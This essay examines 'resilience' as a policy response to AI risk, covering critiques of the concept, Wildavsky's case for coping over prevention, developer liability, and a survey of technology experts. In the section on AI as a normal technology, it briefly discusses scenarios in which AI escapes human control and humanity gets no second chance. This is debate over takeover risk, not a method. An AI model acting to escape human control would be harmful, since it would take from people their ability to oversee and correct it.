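The best reply is to state *S*, *D* and *I* in advance, as Carpenter and colleagues asked with the phrase "resilience of what to what". People will still disagree, but they will know what they disagree about. A claimant with no savings would find it difficult to object to a promise of a resilient society, but if a rule says that nobody should wait more than two extra days for benefits, the claimant can object that two days is too long.

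### Adapting to harms that others cause

Walker and Cooper (2011), in *Genealogies of resilience*, argue that resilience spread so easily from ecology to banking, development aid and national security because it resembles the late philosophy of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. In the early 1970s both Holling and Hayek argued that complex systems cannot be predicted. Holling concluded that managers should keep their options open, while Hayek concluded that governments should not try to steer markets. Holling never cited Hayek, and Walker and Cooper argue only that Hayek's influence made policymakers receptive to Holling's ideas.

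The consequences Walker and Cooper fear are easiest to see in policy documents. In its 2007 homeland security strategy, the US government told Americans to accept "a certain level of risk as a permanent condition", and Walker and Cooper read the strategy as offering resilience in place of prevention. *Roots of Resilience*, a 2008 report from UN agencies, the World Bank and a research institute, expressed the hope that poor villagers would learn to withstand climate change, which they had done little to cause. If every crisis is a normal phase in the life of a complex system, nobody has to answer for it. Walker and Cooper add that such a theory absorbs criticism, because its supporters can treat protests as one more disturbance from which the system learns.

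According to an abstract posted by Foucault News (2018), resilience shifts attention towards survival and recovery after a crisis, and away from the economic policies that made people vulnerable. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, makes a related argument about international aid, where past failures become a reason to hand responsibility to the recipients. In *Resilience: The Governance of Complexity* (2014), David Chandler describes governments that expect to fail and aim to learn from it, which he thinks breaks with traditional liberal politics. Joseph had argued in an earlier article that resilience is familiar free-market policy, described in terms of systems but in practice leaving individuals to look after themselves.

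Walker and Cooper's own article contains a good reason for doubt. Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, used the same theory of complex systems to argue for reforming how regulators handle financial risk. The theory can therefore support both Hayek and bank regulators, so it does not dictate a policy. *Resilience as the policing of critique* makes a similar objection to Mark Neocleous's claim that resilience serves state control and capitalism. It finds the claim too ready-made because no particular group promoted resilience thinking. Mykhnenko (2016), in *Resilience*, questions how much the theory has influenced scholars and governments.

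*Who's got the power?* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) describes how Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist tested the charge that resilience researchers ignore power. They read 183 papers from 2011 and 2012, when criticism was at its strongest. A third described adaptation as something people deliberately plan and organise, which was enough to reject the view that resilience researchers see it only as a system adjusting itself. But two thirds treated adaptability as desirable, openly or vaguely, often without saying for whom. In a larger set of 798 papers, only 44 mentioned power in the title, abstract or keywords, while 198 mentioned some form of the word "transform".

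Hahn works at the centre whose field was being criticised, and 44 papers out of 798 is a weak defence. Keywords are a crude test, though, since a paper can discuss who controls a fishery without using the word "power". More usefully, Hahn and Nykvist propose defining adaptability as the capacity of actors to avoid changes that *they* regard as undesirable. A researcher who uses this definition must say who those actors are.

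Practising for AI outages covers only part of the problem. A benefits office could survive any outage and still give claimants no way to challenge the AI's decisions. If the harm comes from the AI working as intended, people need a right to appeal and a realistic chance of having the office stop using it. Both can be checked in advance, by counting how many appeals succeed and estimating how long it would take to replace the system.

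### Resilience for whom

The geographers Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in 2012 that one should ask for whom a system is resilient and what others lose as a result. Sara Meerow and Joshua Newell later extended the question for cities to "for whom, what, when, where, and why?", and the answer can reverse a decision.

Suppose a hospital group has enough skilled staff to keep only one of its two clinics open when the group's AI fails. The city clinic sees 300 patients a day, and 80% of them could go to another clinic nearby. The rural clinic sees 100 a day, and 10% of them could go elsewhere.

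| Clinic kept open | Patients the group treats | Patients left with no care |
|---|---|---|
| City | 300 | 90 |
| Rural | 100 | 60 |

If a health group can keep only one clinic open during an AI outage, it should choose the city clinic to maintain the most output, but the rural clinic to leave the fewest people without care. A standard that counts only output would therefore direct backups to people who already have alternatives. Regulators can avoid this by setting the limit on disruption for the worst-placed group of patients, though they then have to decide which groups to count.

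### Wildavsky's case against prevention

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that coping with dangers is usually better than preventing them, the reverse of what the critics assume. He called predicting and preventing dangers "anticipation", and coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them "resilience". Most dangers that people predict never arrive, so a society that guards against all of them uses up money and attention it will need for the ones nobody foresaw. Banning every trial that might go wrong also prevents people from learning how to make things safer. Wildavsky favoured anticipation mainly for dangers that people can predict well and know how to deal with.

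The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is an example of what he meant. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

A simple model shows when learning from errors is the better bargain. If the first error costs *c* and each later one costs a fraction *r* of the one before, the total is

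$$c + rc + r^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-r}$$

If the first error costs $10 billion and each later error costs half as much as the one before, all the errors together cost $20 billion. Spending $50 billion to prevent them would be a waste.

But the formula assumes that society survives each error. If a share *t* of errors is fatal, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When one in 50 is fatal, the chance of surviving 35 is about 49%. Learning helps only if people can learn from small errors how to avoid fatal ones, and they may not be able to, just as the office could not learn of its ten-hour threshold from short outages.

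Wildavsky's defenders can answer that caution also harms people, such as patients who die while regulators review a good medicine. This is a strong argument for accepting errors that a society can survive, but a much weaker one for accepting an error that would end the society, because a society can usually make up the losses from waiting later.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, brought this argument to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expected people to stay in control of AI, and expected it to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They therefore made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They opposed nonproliferation, the restriction of powerful AI to a few trusted developers. They thought governments could not enforce it as training becomes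 cheaper, and that it would leave society relying on a handful of companies, any of which might fail. They preferred incident reporting, stronger defences against attacks, and competition, including from models that anyone can download.

This is close to the ecologists' advice on diversity, and the overlapping outages of September 2026 support the worry about relying on a few companies. The main objection is that no society could absorb a loss of control over AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave no one to learn from it. On this view, *t* is close to 1 for such a loss of control.

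Much of the dispute is about facts. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. They agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but disagreed about whether it would arrive soon. Resilience can therefore be the right main policy if AI develops as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but hopeless if it develops as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

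The growth in ChatGPT's users shows that AI has spread faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Ethereum traders already release fewer new programs when an AI model supplier has an outage. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a tool from reorganising work around it, which is slower. But a policy that relies on having decades to adapt needs evidence that adaptation can take that long.

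Most people who study AI resilience do not offer it as a replacement for safeguards. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post that sets out the avoidance, defence and remedy scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, describes resilience as a way to handle the harms that get past a model's safeguards. The post compares AI with cars. Road deaths rose along with the number of vehicles, but seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped bring them down from around 1970, although traffic kept growing. The example is a good one, but it also supports critics of resilience, because drivers were not made safer by being left to adapt to dangerous cars. Manufacturers build the seat belts and crumple zones, and American law has required them to fit seat belts since 1968.

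### Who pays

The same argument has come up in climate policy. In 1992 Al Gore called relying on adaptation "a kind of laziness" because he feared it would weaken the will to cut emissions. In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues found that reading about adaptation did not make people less willing to support cuts. Members of the public may not treat adaptation and emissions cuts as alternatives, but a company that pays for only one of them has more reason to.

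Suppose an AI accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost society $200 billion, and the developer would have to pay a tenth of that. The developer can halve the chance by spending $600 million on precautions. This saves it $1 billion on average, so it spends the money, and society's expected loss is $10 billion. Now suppose the public pays for backups that cut the damage to $110 billion. The precautions would then save the developer only $550 million, so it doesn't take them. The expected loss becomes 10% of $110 billion, or $11 billion, and society is worse off than before it paid for the backups.

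The problem in this example is weak liability. If the developer had to pay a fifth of the damage, the precaution would save it $1.1 billion, so the developer would take it, and the backups would reduce the expected loss to $5.5 billion. Resilience and prevention work well together when the developer is legally liable for a large enough share of the damage.

AI companies already fund resilience. In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, mainly to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI and deceptive content. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". OpenAI compared AI resilience to cybersecurity, in which many organisations protect power grids, hospitals and banks from dangers that no single company could handle.

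No developer could secure every hospital by itself, but Simons and colleagues warn that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword. They note that technology companies use the term to promote their philanthropy and argue against regulation, and that it can make AI's spread seem inevitable and leave everyone downstream to adjust. In the Microsoft documents they examined, advice on recommended uses tended to make customers responsible for safe deployment. The documents also required internal notification and review for many of the most dangerous uses instead of banning them.

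There is little evidence that AI companies' resilience funds have weakened any particular safeguard, and teaching older people to recognise a faked voice is useful whoever pays for it. But resilience measures should also be judged by what they require of the company itself. A grant for voter education does not restrict the model that makes the fakes. A duty to compensate people harmed by an agent, or to shut the agent down within a set time, leaves some of the burden with the company that can prevent the harm.

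### Individual grit and institutions

The technology experts surveyed for *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) mostly reject the idea that individuals should carry the burden of resilience. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University gathered answers from 386 experts, more than 200 of whom wrote essays. They are not a representative sample, so the results describe only the people who replied.

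Among the respondents, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and important social systems within ten years. About half said people would be somewhat to very resilient in the face of that change, while 45% said only a little or not at all. Many called for an "institutions-first" approach instead of relying on personal grit, with independent audits, legal liability for developers and ways to contest AI decisions. The law professor Fernando Barrio wrote that resilience must become "institutional, legal and collective", or it will stay fragile and unequal. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, was more confident in people's "remarkable coping capabilities".

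The survey's question about resilience has the problem that Thorén and Olsson describe. Many respondents expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. Someone who expects that could answer "very resilient", because people will be comfortable, or "not at all", because they will have given up making their own decisions. In her essay, the interfaith leader Angela Butts Chester separates these two meanings, the ability to adapt and the ability to judge, contest and reshape the conditions one is adapting to. The survey's figures cannot show which meaning respondents had in mind.

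Research on past crises does not show that grit is a dependable fallback. *A systematic review of individual, social, and societal resilience factors* found that the same factor often mattered in one study and not in another, and that effects were often small. Even many factors combined did not explain who coped well. The inconsistency appeared at all three levels, so the review does not show that institutional measures are more reliable either. The case for acting through institutions rests more on their power to change an AI system than on evidence that their measures work. If an AI wrongly refuses benefits, for example, only the benefits office can correct the error for everyone, however calmly each claimant responds.

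### Testing the word in policy documents

The critics' questions imply that any document promising resilience should say what is to be resilient, to what, for whom, and how anyone would measure it. Two prominent documents on AI do only part of this. One is OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* of November 2025, which calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem". The other is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts. The British rules for banks are included for comparison.

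| Document | Of what? | To what? | For whom? | How measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recommendations | Society | The risks of AI in general | Everyone | No measure |
| International AI Safety Report | Infrastructure and institutions, among other things | Harms that safeguards fail to prevent | Society as a whole | No required level; it notes how little evidence exists |
| British rules for banks | Each important service | "Severe but plausible" disruptions | Customers and the financial system | Usually the longest tolerable interruption |

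Neither of the two AI documents gives a reader a way to tell whether a country became more resilient between 2025 and 2026. They are not regulations, though, and it would be unfair to expect a scientific assessment to set limits for hospitals. The Safety Report also acknowledges the missing evidence, and OpenAI's recommendations include shared safety standards for the leading developers, so neither document presents resilience as the only protection.

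A government could close much of the gap with a one-sentence promise for each essential service. For example, it might promise that if any single AI supplier withdraws, no patient, in the countryside or the cities, will wait more than an hour longer for emergency care. Officials could test that promise in a drill, and a rural patient who waited three extra hours could show that the government had broken it.
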